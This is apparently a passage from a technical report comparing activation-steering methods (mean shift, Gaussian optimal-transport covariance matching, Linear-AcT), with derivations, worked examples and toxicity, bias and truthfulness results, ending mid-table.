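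*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of its shift in standard deviations. It ranks attention heads by how well a linear classifier can read truthfulness from them, selects the top $K$, and shifts each one by $\alpha\sigma\theta$, where $\alpha$ is the multiplier, $\theta$ is a "truthful" direction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it. In the version based on means, $\theta$ is $\delta$ scaled to length 1, so the edit equals the mean shift when $\alpha = \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is computed over both classes together and they are equally large, this ratio can't exceed 2, because the gap between the means alone makes $\sigma$ at least $\lVert\delta\rVert/2$. Any $\alpha$ above 2 then overshoots the target mean.

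In practice, people choose $\alpha$ by trial. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the choice "largely heuristic" and recommends first finding the largest strength at which the output doesn't degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss in quality within a set limit. Makarov's toxicity scores kept falling well past strength 1. This is consistent with the proposition, which covers only the average activation at one site and not the text the model generates. A strength of 1 is best seen as a reference point, beyond which the edit moves the average source activation past the average for preferred text.

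A second, more serious mismatch is that the proposition moves only source activations, while contrastive activation addition moves all of them. In the example, the two means then end up at (5,6) and (8,10), as far apart as before, so a linear classifier separates the sets just as easily. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) explains that the edit does not depend on how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same $\alpha$ gives different results in different contexts. Singh and colleagues therefore use a gate during generation, editing an activation only if it is closer to $\mu_s$ than to $\mu_t$. This rule worked better for them than a trained classifier.

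A separate argument supports using this direction even without a gate. In an earlier post, EleutherAI considered a model that extracts the concept with an unknown linear predictor, which may match the researcher's labels only loosely. If that predictor does better than a constant on the labels, its weight vector must have a positive inner product with $\delta$, so adding $\delta$ always moves its score the right way. Any other direction would move the score the wrong way for some such predictor. The argument does not determine how far to push, and the guaranteed effect may be tiny.

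### Spread, correlations and nonlinear readers

A translation shifts every source activation by the same vector. This preserves the distances between source activations, so any clusters within the set remain. It also preserves the covariance, so the two sets still differ in spread and correlation.

A nonlinear classifier can use these differences. All four target points lie at distance 1 from the shared mean (5,6), while two of the shifted source points, (3,5) and (7,7), lie at distance 2.24. A rule that labels the more distant points "source" classifies six of the eight points correctly. The layers above an edit are nonlinear, so they could in principle separate the classes in a similar way. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from separating the classes without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known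 in detail.

An edit that depends on the label can even add information of this kind. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on activations shifted according to their labels often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original activations. This problem is less likely in steering, because a frozen language model can't adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

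At the last layer, if only a linear map and the conversion to probabilities follow, adding a fixed vector adds a fixed amount to each token's score. The odds between any two tokens therefore change by the same factor in every context where the edit applies. A mean shift there can make slurs rarer in general, but it can't make a word less likely in an insult without also affecting it in a medical text, unless the gate turns the edit off for the medical text.

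*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption in terms of optimal transport. A pure translation is the optimal map between two Gaussian distributions only when their covariances are identical.

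## Matching the spread as well: the Gaussian optimal transport map

The mean shift is the smallest edit that moves the source mean onto the target mean, but it leaves the spread and correlations of the source activations unchanged. Singh and colleagues derived a second map, MiMiC ("Minimally Modified Counterfactuals"), that also gives the source activations the covariance of the target set. Like their mean shift, it changes only source activations.

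### Deriving the map

Among all affine maps $f(h) = Wh + b$ that give the source activations the mean $\mu_t$ and the covariance $\Sigma_t$, MiMiC is the one with the smallest average squared movement $E\lVert f(h)-h\rVert^2$. If both covariances have full rank, the solution is

$$W = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - W\mu_s .$$

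Here $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is $\Sigma$, and $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is its inverse. Singh and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers again, but a more direct argument gives the same formula.

1. The mean constraint fixes $b$, as it did for the mean shift, so $f(h) = \mu_t + W(h-\mu_s)$.
2. The covariance of the edited activations is $W\Sigma_sW^\top$, which has to equal $\Sigma_t$.
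3. Many matrices satisfy this. They all have the form $W = \Sigma_t^{1/2} R\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a rotation or reflection. Such a $W$ first whitens the source cloud, then turns it by $R$, then gives it the target's covariance. Turning a whitened cloud leaves its covariance unchanged, so the constraint doesn't restrict $R$.
4. The cost decides between them. Writing $\delta = \mu_t-\mu_s$ and multiplying out,
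$$E\lVert f(h)-h\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t - 2\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_s).$$
Only the last term depends on $R$. The best map therefore maximises $\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$, the covariance of each coordinate with its own edited value, summed over coordinates.
5. This trace equals $\operatorname{tr}(R\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t^{1/2})$. If $\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t^{1/2}$ has the SVD $USV^\top$, the trace is largest at $R = VU^\top$, and substituting that $R$ into step 3 gives the formula for $W$.

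The resulting $W$ is symmetric, and a short calculation confirms that it produces the right covariance:

$$W\Sigma_sW = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2} = \Sigma_t .$$

The constraints alone do not determine $W$, because $R$ remains free until the cost fixes it. Singh and colleagues say in their appendix that the constraints are enough and the objective is irrelevant, though the formula they give is still right. Abdullaev and colleagues correctly state that $W$ is the only *positive definite* solution of $W\Sigma_sW^\top = \Sigma_t$.

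### The link to optimal transport

The formula in step 4 extends to edits $f$ that aren't affine. For any edit that reaches the target mean and covariance, the last term becomes twice the sum of the covariances between each coordinate's old and new values, and this sum can't exceed the maximum in step 5. A nonlinear map therefore can't match the target mean and covariance with less movement than the affine map.

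The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution. If both sets are Gaussian, the map therefore turns the whole source distribution into the target distribution. It does so with the smallest possible average squared distance between original and edited activations, which makes it the optimal transport map. Knott and Smith published this result in 1984. If the activations are not Gaussian, the edited source set still has the target's mean and covariance, but it can differ from the target in every other respect.

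The smallest achievable cost, which Abdullaev and colleagues give as the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t - 2\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

The first term comes from shifting the mean, and the rest comes from matching the covariance. If $\Sigma_s = \Sigma_t = \Sigma$, the product inside the root is $\Sigma^2$, so $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = I$. The rest is then zero, and the map is the mean shift. Covariance matching can improve on the mean shift only where the two sets differ in spread or correlation.

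### Worked examples

Let the source have mean (2,0) and covariance $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$, and the target mean (0,1) and the identity as covariance. The formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1).$$

The point (4,1) lies one standard deviation to the right of the source mean, since the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 in the source. The covariance map sends it to (1,2), one standard deviation to the right of the target mean, where the standard deviation is 1. The mean shift adds (−2,1) and sends it to (2,2), two target standard deviations to the right of the target mean, in a region where preferred text seldom produces activations.

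The average squared movement is 5 for the mean shift and 6 for the covariance map. The matrix $\operatorname{diag}(-0.5, 1)$ also satisfies the covariance constraint, but it reflects the cloud as well as shrinking it, which raises the average squared movement to 14.

When the coordinates are correlated, $W$ also has to mix them. To go from the identity covariance to one with correlated coordinates, the formula reduces to a matrix square root:

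$$\Sigma_t = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W = \Sigma_t^{1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.37&0.37\\0.37&1.37\end{pmatrix}.$$

A source activation one unit above the source mean in the first coordinate ends up 1.37 units above the target mean in that coordinate and 0.37 units above it in the second.

In the eight-point example, a rule based on distance from the shared mean (5,6) could still pick out two of the four source points after the mean shift. The covariance map sends the source points to about (4.05, 5.68), (5.32, 5.05), (4.68, 6.95) and (5.95, 6.32). These all lie at distance 1 from the mean, as the target points do, so the rule no longer works. The squared movement, averaged over both sets, is 12.9, compared with 12.5 for the mean shift. The edited points form the same square as the target points but turned by about 18 degrees, so a more flexible classifier could still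 learn to tell the two sets apart.

### Bias by neighbours

In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg pointed out that word embeddings can still cluster by gender after a debiasing method has removed the gender direction. If most of a vector's nearest neighbours share its gender, the information is still there, even though a linear classifier can't find it. They called this bias by neighbours. Singh and colleagues turn it into a quantity that they can prove something about. Let $s$ and $s'$ be two independent edited source activations and $t$ a target activation. The expected bias by neighbours is

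$$\Big|\,E\lVert s-s'\rVert^2 - E\lVert s-t\rVert^2\,\Big| .$$

The first expectation is twice the total variance of the edited source set. The second is the sum of the total variances of the edited source set and the target set, plus the squared distance between their means. The two expectations differ by $|\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s - \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t|$ after a mean shift, but they are equal after covariance matching, whatever the shapes of the distributions. In the eight-point example, the mean shift leaves an average squared distance of 6 within the source set and 4 between the sets, and the covariance map brings both to 2.

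This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The definition depends only on the total variance, so a mean shift combined with one uniform rescaling would also satisfy it. It also averages over all pairs, most of which are far apart, so it can miss bias among close neighbours. For example, in one dimension, half of the source activations could be at −1 and half at 1, with a quarter of the target activations at −1.41, half at 0 and a quarter at 1.41. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected bias by neighbours is zero. But the closest neighbours of a source activation at 1 all share its label, because half of the source set is at 1 and the nearest target activation is 0.41 away. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still encode bias, and they measured this separately.

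### Biographies

Their first experiment used Bios, a collection of short biographies from the web that records each person's gender and one of 28 professions. They reduced each biography to a single last-layer vector from BERT, GPT-2 or Llama2-7B. A classifier with one hidden layer predicted gender from the vector with 96.8% accuracy, and the edit moved every vector that the classifier labelled male towards the female set. After the edit, they trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the shares of men and women that the regression classified correctly, then took the root mean square of the 28 differences.

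| Edit | BERT: gap (accuracy) | GPT-2: gap (accuracy) | Llama2-7B: gap (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.143 (78.6%) |
| LEACE | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.133 (79.5%) |
| Mean shift | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.139 (79.7%) |
| Mean and covariance | 0.093 (78.5%) | 0.070 (66.0%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

On Llama2-7B, covariance matching cut the gap by 41%, compared with 3% for the mean shift. Accuracy fell slightly. Another method, which also uses optimal transport but corrects the classifier's predictions afterwards, left larger gaps on BERT and GPT-2, lowered accuracy by about five points, and failed to converge on Llama2-7B.

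Covariance probably matters to a logistic regression, even though the model is linear, because the gap depends on how many people score above a threshold. Equal means give men and women the same average score for "surgeon", but if one group's scores are more spread out, a different share of that group scores above the threshold. Matching the covariances gives both groups the same variance on every linear score. As with LEACE, the match holds over all biographies and not within each profession, so a gap can remain.

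Singh and colleagues also sampled 1,000 biographies and found the 128 nearest neighbours of each by cosine similarity. After covariance matching, about 52% of the neighbours described someone of the same gender as the sampled biography, which is close to chance, since 52% of the biographies in the dataset describe men. The mean shift also visibly weakened the clustering by gender, but by less. In these data, at least, local structure behaved roughly as the theorem about averages would suggest.

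### Dialects

The second experiment varied the amount of bias in the training data. It used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, labelled for sentiment by their emojis. In every subset, half the tweets were positive and half were in African-American English, but the share of African-American English tweets that were positive ranged from 50% to 95%. The edit moved the Llama2-7B vectors of Standard American English tweets towards those of African-American English tweets, and a logistic regression then predicted sentiment.

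Without an edit, the gap between dialects rose from 0.064 in the balanced subset to 0.193 in the most skewed one. With either edit, it stayed below 0.09 in all ten subsets. The mean shift gave the smaller gap in seven of them, so covariance matching did not help here. Perhaps the two dialects have similar covariances in this model, which would make the two maps nearly the same.

Singh and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as moderate, but in their appendix it falls from 90.7% to 64.7% with both maps in the most skewed subset. There, 95% of the tweets in one dialect are positive and 95% of those in the other are negative. Some of the drop occurs because the classifier can no longer use dialect to predict sentiment. However, 64.7% is also far below the 84.5% that the unedited classifier reached on balanced data. Because the difference between the dialect means is largely a difference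 in sentiment, the edit makes negative tweets resemble positive ones. No formula based on the two sets' means and covariances can separate properties that occur together in the examples.

### Toxicity in GPT-2

To test generation, Singh and colleagues applied both maps to GPT-2 large, using their distance-based gate. The model continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts by up to 20 tokens each. They scored toxicity with Perspective and took the trained baselines' scores from an earlier paper by Pozzobon and colleagues.

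| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unedited | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Mean shift | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Mean and covariance | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| PPLM | 0.38 | 0.24 | 32.6 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 |
| GeDi | 0.24 | 0.06 | 48.1 |
| UDDIA | 0.24 | 0.04 | 26.8 |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.1 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |

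Covariance matching lowered expected maximum toxicity by about a quarter, and the mean shift lowered it by 15%. The covariance map did about as well as DAPT, which trains the model further on non-toxic text. DExperts, which corrects each prediction with separately trained expert and anti-expert models, lowered toxicity much more than either map. Its text was also more fluent, as measured by perplexity under GPT-2 XL. Singh and colleagues note that their maps don't need fine-tuning or gradients during generation, whereas the baselines need one or the other.

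They attribute the shortfall to the linearity of the maps, as well as to the mismatch between fitting on last tokens and editing at every step. Editing only the last layer may also contribute. The gate limits the effect too. Applying the covariance map to every activation instead lowered expected maximum toxicity to 0.17, below every baseline, but severely damaged ordinary text.

The sample outputs show both the benefit and the drawback. For a prompt about buying earmuffs because "it's minus 10 million degrees", the original model continued with an obscenity and the edited one with "Fahrenheit". For another prompt, the edited model began a sentence about climate science and then kept repeating the word "science".

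The covariance map lowered toxicity more and raised perplexity more than the mean shift did, but a stronger mean shift would be expected to do the same, so this comparison doesn't establish that matching the covariance helped. Singh and colleagues fixed the strength at 1, as their derivation requires, so they didn't test whether a mean shift of strength 1.5 or 2 would have reached the same toxicity and perplexity.

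### Editing facts with the same formula

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same map to change facts that a model has memorised. To change who the US president is in the model's answers, it collects prompts such as "The US president is" and "The son of the US president is", written by a person or another language model. The source set is the last-layer activations at the end of these prompts. For the target set, SAKE prefixes each prompt with an instruction that makes the unedited model give the new answer, and records the activation again.

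A map with $W \ne I$ is plausible here because the answers to the first and second prompts are different names, so the prompts need different corrections. A mean shift would apply the same correction to both.

Each fact has its own map, so an engineer can remove one edit without affecting the others. The system applies a map only when the prompt's representation is within distance $\epsilon$ of the centre of that fact's source set. In a test on 150 facts, a larger $\epsilon$ covered more paraphrases but also changed more answers to unrelated prompts.

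Scialanga and colleagues report that, on GPT2-XL and Llama 2-7B, their edits generalised to logical implications and persisted in distracting or sceptical contexts better than those of ROME and MEMIT, two methods that change the model's weights. Their edits also did better than activation addition, but this is weak evidence about the effect of covariance. Their version of activation addition used a single pair of prompts, so the advantage may come from using many prompts per fact. They also write that the map eliminates bias by neighbours, which is true only for the average over pairs.

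### Newer models and a tuned mean shift

The most informative later test is in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* by Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), who used MiMiC as a baseline for their own nonlinear method. They fitted toxicity edits on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 benign Jigsaw sentences and had the models continue 500 toxic prompts. For truthfulness, they fitted on half of the TruthfulQA questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Two judge models decided whether each free-form answer was truthful and whether it was informative. MiMiC as published has no strength setting, but for the mean shift they tried strength 1 and several larger values, up to 23 on Falcon-7B, and reported the best result.

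| Model | Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | Truthful and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | None | 0.255 | 15.4 | 29.1 |
| | Mean shift | 0.076 | 75.6 | 37.9 |
| | Mean and covariance | 0.240 | 15.0 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.207 | 18.5 | 36.9 |
| | Mean shift | 0.167 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
| | Mean and covariance | 0.192 | 18.9 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | None | 0.218 | 18.6 | 43.0 |
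| | Mean shift | 0.152 | 19.6 | 61.0 |
| | Mean and covariance | 0.198 | 18.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.194 | 22.2 | 64.8 |
| | Mean shift | 0.119 | 28.2 | 67.7 |
| | Mean and covariance | 0.176 | 21.2 | 62.5 |

The ranking is the reverse of the one on GPT-2. The tuned mean shift did best on both toxicity and truthfulness in all four models. On Falcon-7B the toxicity result shows little, because perplexity rose fivefold and the text is largely incoherent. But on Mistral-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, fluency barely dropped and the mean shift was clearly ahead. The covariance map reduced toxicity by only 6 to 9%.

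Covariance matching lowered the truthfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B. The share of truthful answers rose from 78.3% to 82.9%, but the share of informative ones fell from 86.4% to 79.0%, so the edit mostly made the model's answers more noncommittal.

Dalili and colleagues also tested the maps on ordinary preference data, 10,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers from the UltraFeedback collection, and neither map achieved much. When a reward model compared edited with unedited answers, the edited answers won between 48.5% and 54.9% of comparisons with the covariance map and between 49.9% and 53.7% with the mean shift, where 50% means no change.

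The tuning probably accounts for much of the mean shift's lead. Giving the covariance map its own strength takes some care. The obvious choice, $h + \alpha\,(f(h)-h)$, multiplies deviations from the source mean by $I + \alpha(W-I)$. In the first worked example, $W$ halves deviations in the first coordinate. At $\alpha = 2$ the multiplier for that coordinate is zero, so every activation gets the same value in it, and at $\alpha = 3$ the multiplier is −0.5, so deviations change sign. A safer version leaves $W$ unchanged and scales only the translation, giving $\mu_s + W(h-\mu_s) + \alpha\delta$.

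Too little data probably also hurt the full-covariance map. A training half of TruthfulQA contained about 1,300 true and 1,700 false answers, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of LLaMA3.1-8B, so neither covariance matrix had full rank. The 5,000 sentences per class in the toxicity test barely exceed the number of coordinates. GPT-2 large has only 1,280, which made its covariances much easier to estimate. These results are therefore evidence against using the full-covariance map with a few thousand examples and a large model, which is how people are likely to use it. They are weaker evidence that the target's covariance contains nothing useful.

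### Shrinking the problem

*From Suppression to Repair* (2026) adapts the map to scarce data. Its source set contains activations from hallucinated outputs, in which a vision-language model describes objects missing from the image, and its target set contains activations from faithful outputs. The method projects both sets onto a subspace, applies the shrinkage formula given earlier to each covariance, and adds a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the identity. It then computes the transport map in that subspace.

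The shrinkage coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much of the covariance information the map uses. At $\lambda = 0$, the map is the full transport map within the subspace. At $\lambda = 1$, both covariances are multiples of the identity and, ignoring $\epsilon$, $W$ becomes $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s}$ times the identity. The edit is then a mean shift with one uniform rescaling. In the first worked example, the scale factor is 0.63, and the point (4,1) goes to (1.26, 1.63) instead of (1,2). The first coordinate shrinks too little, and the second shrinks even though its spread was already right.

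The subspace also makes the covariances easier to estimate, but as with PCA, the edit can't correct differences between the two sets that lie outside the subspace.

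## Shifting and scaling each coordinate: linear activation transport

Linear-AcT (linear activation transport), the coordinate-wise map of Rodríguez and colleagues, doesn't need the large samples that covariance matching does. It fits a separate slope and intercept to each coordinate of an activation. Setting every slope to 1 leaves only the mean shift, a version they call Mean-AcT. They fit both versions in the same way, so comparing the two isolates the effect of scaling better than the tests of covariance matching could.

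### Transport in one dimension

In one dimension, sorting two samples is enough to find the optimal transport map between them. Take two source values $x_1 < x_2$ and two target values $y_1 < y_2$. Sending $x_1$ to $y_2$ and $x_2$ to $y_1$ makes the total squared movement larger by $2(x_2-x_1)(y_2-y_1)$ than keeping them in order. The optimal map therefore sends the smallest source value to the smallest target value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. For whole distributions, it sends each source value to the target value at the same percentile.

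These pairs are not based on what the texts say. The lowest values of two coordinates may come from different comments, so the method works with unpaired examples.

For every coordinate at every site, the sorted pairs define a curve with as many points as there are texts. Rodríguez and colleagues replace each curve with a straight line to save memory and keep generation fast. They observe that activation distributions in current models mostly have a single peak, which makes a line a reasonable choice. A coordinate whose values fall into two separate groups would need a curve.

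Let $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ be the sorted source values of one coordinate, $y_{(1)} \le \dots \le y_{(n)}$ the sorted target values, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ their means. The slope $\omega$ and intercept $\beta$ minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_{(i)} - \omega x_{(i)} - \beta\big)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\beta = \bar y - \omega\bar x$. The edit therefore moves the source mean onto the target mean whatever the slope is. Substituting this $\beta$ leaves a sum that depends only on $\omega$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

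$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (x_{(i)}-\bar x)(y_{(i)}-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_{(i)}-\bar x)^2}.$$

The November 2024 version of the paper by Rodríguez and colleagues has the target values in the denominator by mistake. The final version, published at ICLR 2025, has the source values there, as the derivation requires.

Suppose the source values are 1, 2, 3 and the target values are 2, 4, 9. The source mean is 2, with deviations −1, 0, 1, and the target mean is 5, with deviations −3, −1, 4. The numerator is $3 + 0 + 4 = 7$ and the denominator is 2, so the slope is 3.5 and the intercept is $5 - 7 = -2$. With the misprinted formula, the slope would be $7/26 \approx 0.27$, and the edit would map the three source values into the range from 4.73 to 5.27.

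| Map | Slope | Intercept | 1, 2, 3 become | Squared error against 2, 4, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 1 | 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 14 |
| Linear-AcT | 3.5 | −2 | 1.5, 5, 8.5 | 1.50 |
| Gaussian map | 3.61 | −2.21 | 1.39, 5, 8.61 | 1.52 |

The Gaussian map is covariance matching in one dimension, where the matrix $W$ reduces to the ratio of standard deviations $\sigma_t/\sigma_s$. The Linear-AcT slope is $r\,\sigma_t/\sigma_s$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sorted lists. Here $r$ is 0.97, and it reaches 1 only when the two distributions have the same shape. Linear-AcT therefore usually gives edited values that are slightly less spread out than the target values but closer to them individually. The difference is small in this example, and both maps come much closer to the target than the mean shift does.

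### What independent coordinates miss

For the eight-point example from the start of this report, both slopes are 0.5 and the intercepts are 4 and 5. The source points (0,1), (2,1), (2,3), (4,3) move to (4,5.5), (5,5.5), (5,6.5), (6,6.5). The means now match, and so does the variance of the first coordinate. The second coordinate has a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.5, because its sorted source and target values, paired in order, don't lie on a line.

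The edit doesn't change the correlation between the coordinates, which matters if a later layer combines them. For example, the difference between the first and second coordinates has a variance of 0.25 after the edit, but 1 in the target set.

In an extreme case, the map changes nothing even though the source and target sets have no point in common. Suppose the source set is (−1,−1) and (1,1), and the target set is (−1,1) and (1,−1). Each coordinate takes the values −1 and 1 in both sets, so every slope is 1 and every intercept is 0. If toxic text differed from civil text only in which features occur together, Linear-AcT would leave the toxic text's activations unchanged.

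The result also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations, fitting the map and rotating back gives a different edit than fitting without rotation, whereas the mean shift and covariance matching would give the same edit either way. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that treating the coordinates as independent is a simplification and name joint distributions as future work.

### Fitting one layer after another

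An edit at one layer changes the activations that reach every later layer, so maps fitted on the unedited model don't match the activations they will receive. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the map for the first site, run the texts again with that edit active, fit the second map on the new activations, and continue to the last site. This roughly doubles the computation needed to collect activations, but the whole procedure still takes far less computation than training.

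Refitting should prevent the model from correcting the same difference twice. Suppose a coordinate has a source mean of 0 and a target mean of 1 at the first site, and the layer between the two sites doubles it. The shifts fitted on the unedited model are 1 at the first site and 2 at the second. With both active, the first shift moves the source mean from 0 to 1, the layer doubles it to 2, and the second shift moves it to 4, although the unedited target mean at the second site is 2.

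Refitting solves this if the target texts run through the unedited model, because then no gap remains at the second site and the second shift is zero. In Rodríguez and colleagues' definition, however, the target texts also pass through the earlier edits. Their mean at the second site is then 4, so the gap is again 2 and refitting changes nothing. The same would happen for a mean shift in any model with linear layers. Because real layers are nonlinear, refitting can still have some effect.

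Refitting has a small measured effect. Rodríguez and colleagues compared it with fitting all sites at once in six settings on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. In all six, refitting lowered the share of toxic continuations and raised perplexity on Wikipedia. With Linear-AcT at Gemma2-2B's attention outputs, for example, the toxic share fell from 0.97% to 0.90%. They conclude that refitting gives better control, but every toxicity difference is smaller than the spread between runs, and a slightly stronger edit would produce the same pattern.

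### Strength from 0 to 1

Both methods set the strength $\alpha$ by interpolating between the original value and the edited one:

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,(\omega x + \beta).$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the values 1, 2 and 3 in the first example become 1.25, 3.5 and 5.75, each halfway to its full edit. Because the values are sorted, the slope is never negative, so the edit never reverses the order of two values when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

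Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this makes the strength easier to interpret than the unbounded multipliers of earlier methods. The argument is stronger for Linear-AcT than for Mean-AcT, because Mean-AcT sets $\omega = 1$, which reduces the formula to $x + \alpha\beta$, the same form as contrastive activation addition with its free multiplier. Both formulas also allow $\alpha > 1$, and Rodríguez and colleagues used such values when inducing concepts. Optimal transport does give a reason to try $\alpha = 1$ first.

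A strength of 1 worked well in the main language-model tests. The MLP outputs of Llama3-8B were an exception: the best strength within the perplexity limit was 0.9 for Mean-AcT and 0.8 for Linear-AcT, and MMLU accuracy still fell by three to five points. In the image generator SDXL, Linear-AcT at strength 1 raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to 95%.

### Earlier methods as linear maps

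Rodríguez and colleagues also rewrite ten steering methods, including their own, in the form $\omega x + \beta$ for each coordinate:

| Method | Slope $\omega$ | Intercept $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | 0 | Target mean |
| AURA | Lower for coordinates that separate toxic from non-toxic text well | 0 |
| Activation addition | 1 | Difference between two prompts |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1 | Difference of means |
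| Representation engineering | 1 | Difference between contrasting prompts, recomputed for each input |
| EAST | 1 | Approximately the target mean |
| Inference-time intervention, mean version (ITI-M) | 1 | Difference of means |
| Inference-time intervention, classifier version (ITI-C) | 1 | Direction from a linear classifier |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | Difference of means |
| Linear-AcT | Least-squares slope | $\bar y - \omega\bar x$ |

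Seven of the ten methods leave the spread of each coordinate unchanged. Three of those seven use the same formula but differ in their pooling rule, choice of sites and fitting order. Among the other three methods, AURA only dampens coordinates and Det-zero replaces a coordinate with a constant, so Linear-AcT is the only method in the list that fits a shift and a scale together.

The methods that share this form differ in some ways. Representation engineering computes a new intercept for every input, so it isn't a fixed map. Det-zero and AURA edit only the coordinates that pass a detection test. In the toxicity experiments, Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT leave a value unedited if it falls outside the range observed in the source set. This rule makes the edit non-affine, so it can't be merged into the weights.

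### Toxicity

For the main toxicity test, each model continued 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Rodríguez and colleagues repeated this five times. For each method, they considered only the tested strengths that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1, and kept the one with the lowest toxicity. The table shows each method at the type of site where it worked best.

| Model | Edit | Flagged by classifier (%) | Flagged by judge model (%) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, own output | MMLU (%) |
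|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17 | 13.4 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| | Activation addition | 3.96 | 13.4 | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0 |
| | AURA | 2.12 | 9.0 | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0 |
| | ITI-C | 0.74 | 5.4 | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 4.1 | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 4.1 | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80 | 15.0 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
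| | Activation addition | 5.57 | 15.7 | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5 |
| | AURA | 1.90 | 8.1 | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5 |
| | ITI-C | 1.60 | 6.5 | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| | Mean-AcT | 1.38 | 5.6 | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.35 | 6.7 | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

Linear-AcT cut the share of toxic continuations by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B, while fluency and accuracy fell modestly. Small differences between the lowest toxicity rates mean little, since 0.56% of 1,000 continuations is five or six texts. The judge model flagged several times as many continuations as the classifier did, so a good deal of toxicity may remain.

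Mean-AcT reduced toxicity as well as Linear-AcT did. On Gemma2-2B it reached the same toxicity with a smaller rise in both perplexities and a smaller loss on MMLU. On Llama3-8B, toxicity measured by the classifier was about the same for both methods, but the judge model flagged fewer continuations with Mean-AcT.

The results are similar across sites. At the attention outputs of Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT was slightly better (0.90% against 1.06%, within the spread between runs), and at the MLP outputs the two tied at 1.30%. At all three types of site, adding scaling raised perplexity on Wikipedia and lowered MMLU accuracy.

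Scaling did help preserve variety. Rodríguez and colleagues measured self-BLEU, which is higher when texts share more phrases. Self-BLEU was 0.130 for the original model, 0.134 with Linear-AcT and 0.140 with Mean-AcT, with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.003. The mean shift apparently makes the continuations a little more alike.

### Truthfulness

The TruthfulQA results are slightly more favourable to scaling. For this test, Rodríguez and colleagues considered only the strengths at which a competing method's MMLU accuracy was about as high as their own method's, and chose the one with the best MC1 score.

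| Edit | Gemma2-2B: MC1 | MC2 | MMLU | Llama3-8B: MC1 | MC2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.05 | 32.80 | 53.10 | 25.46 | 40.27 | 65.35 |
| Activation addition | 23.01 | 34.76 | 52.83 | 26.19 | 40.88 | 65.42 |
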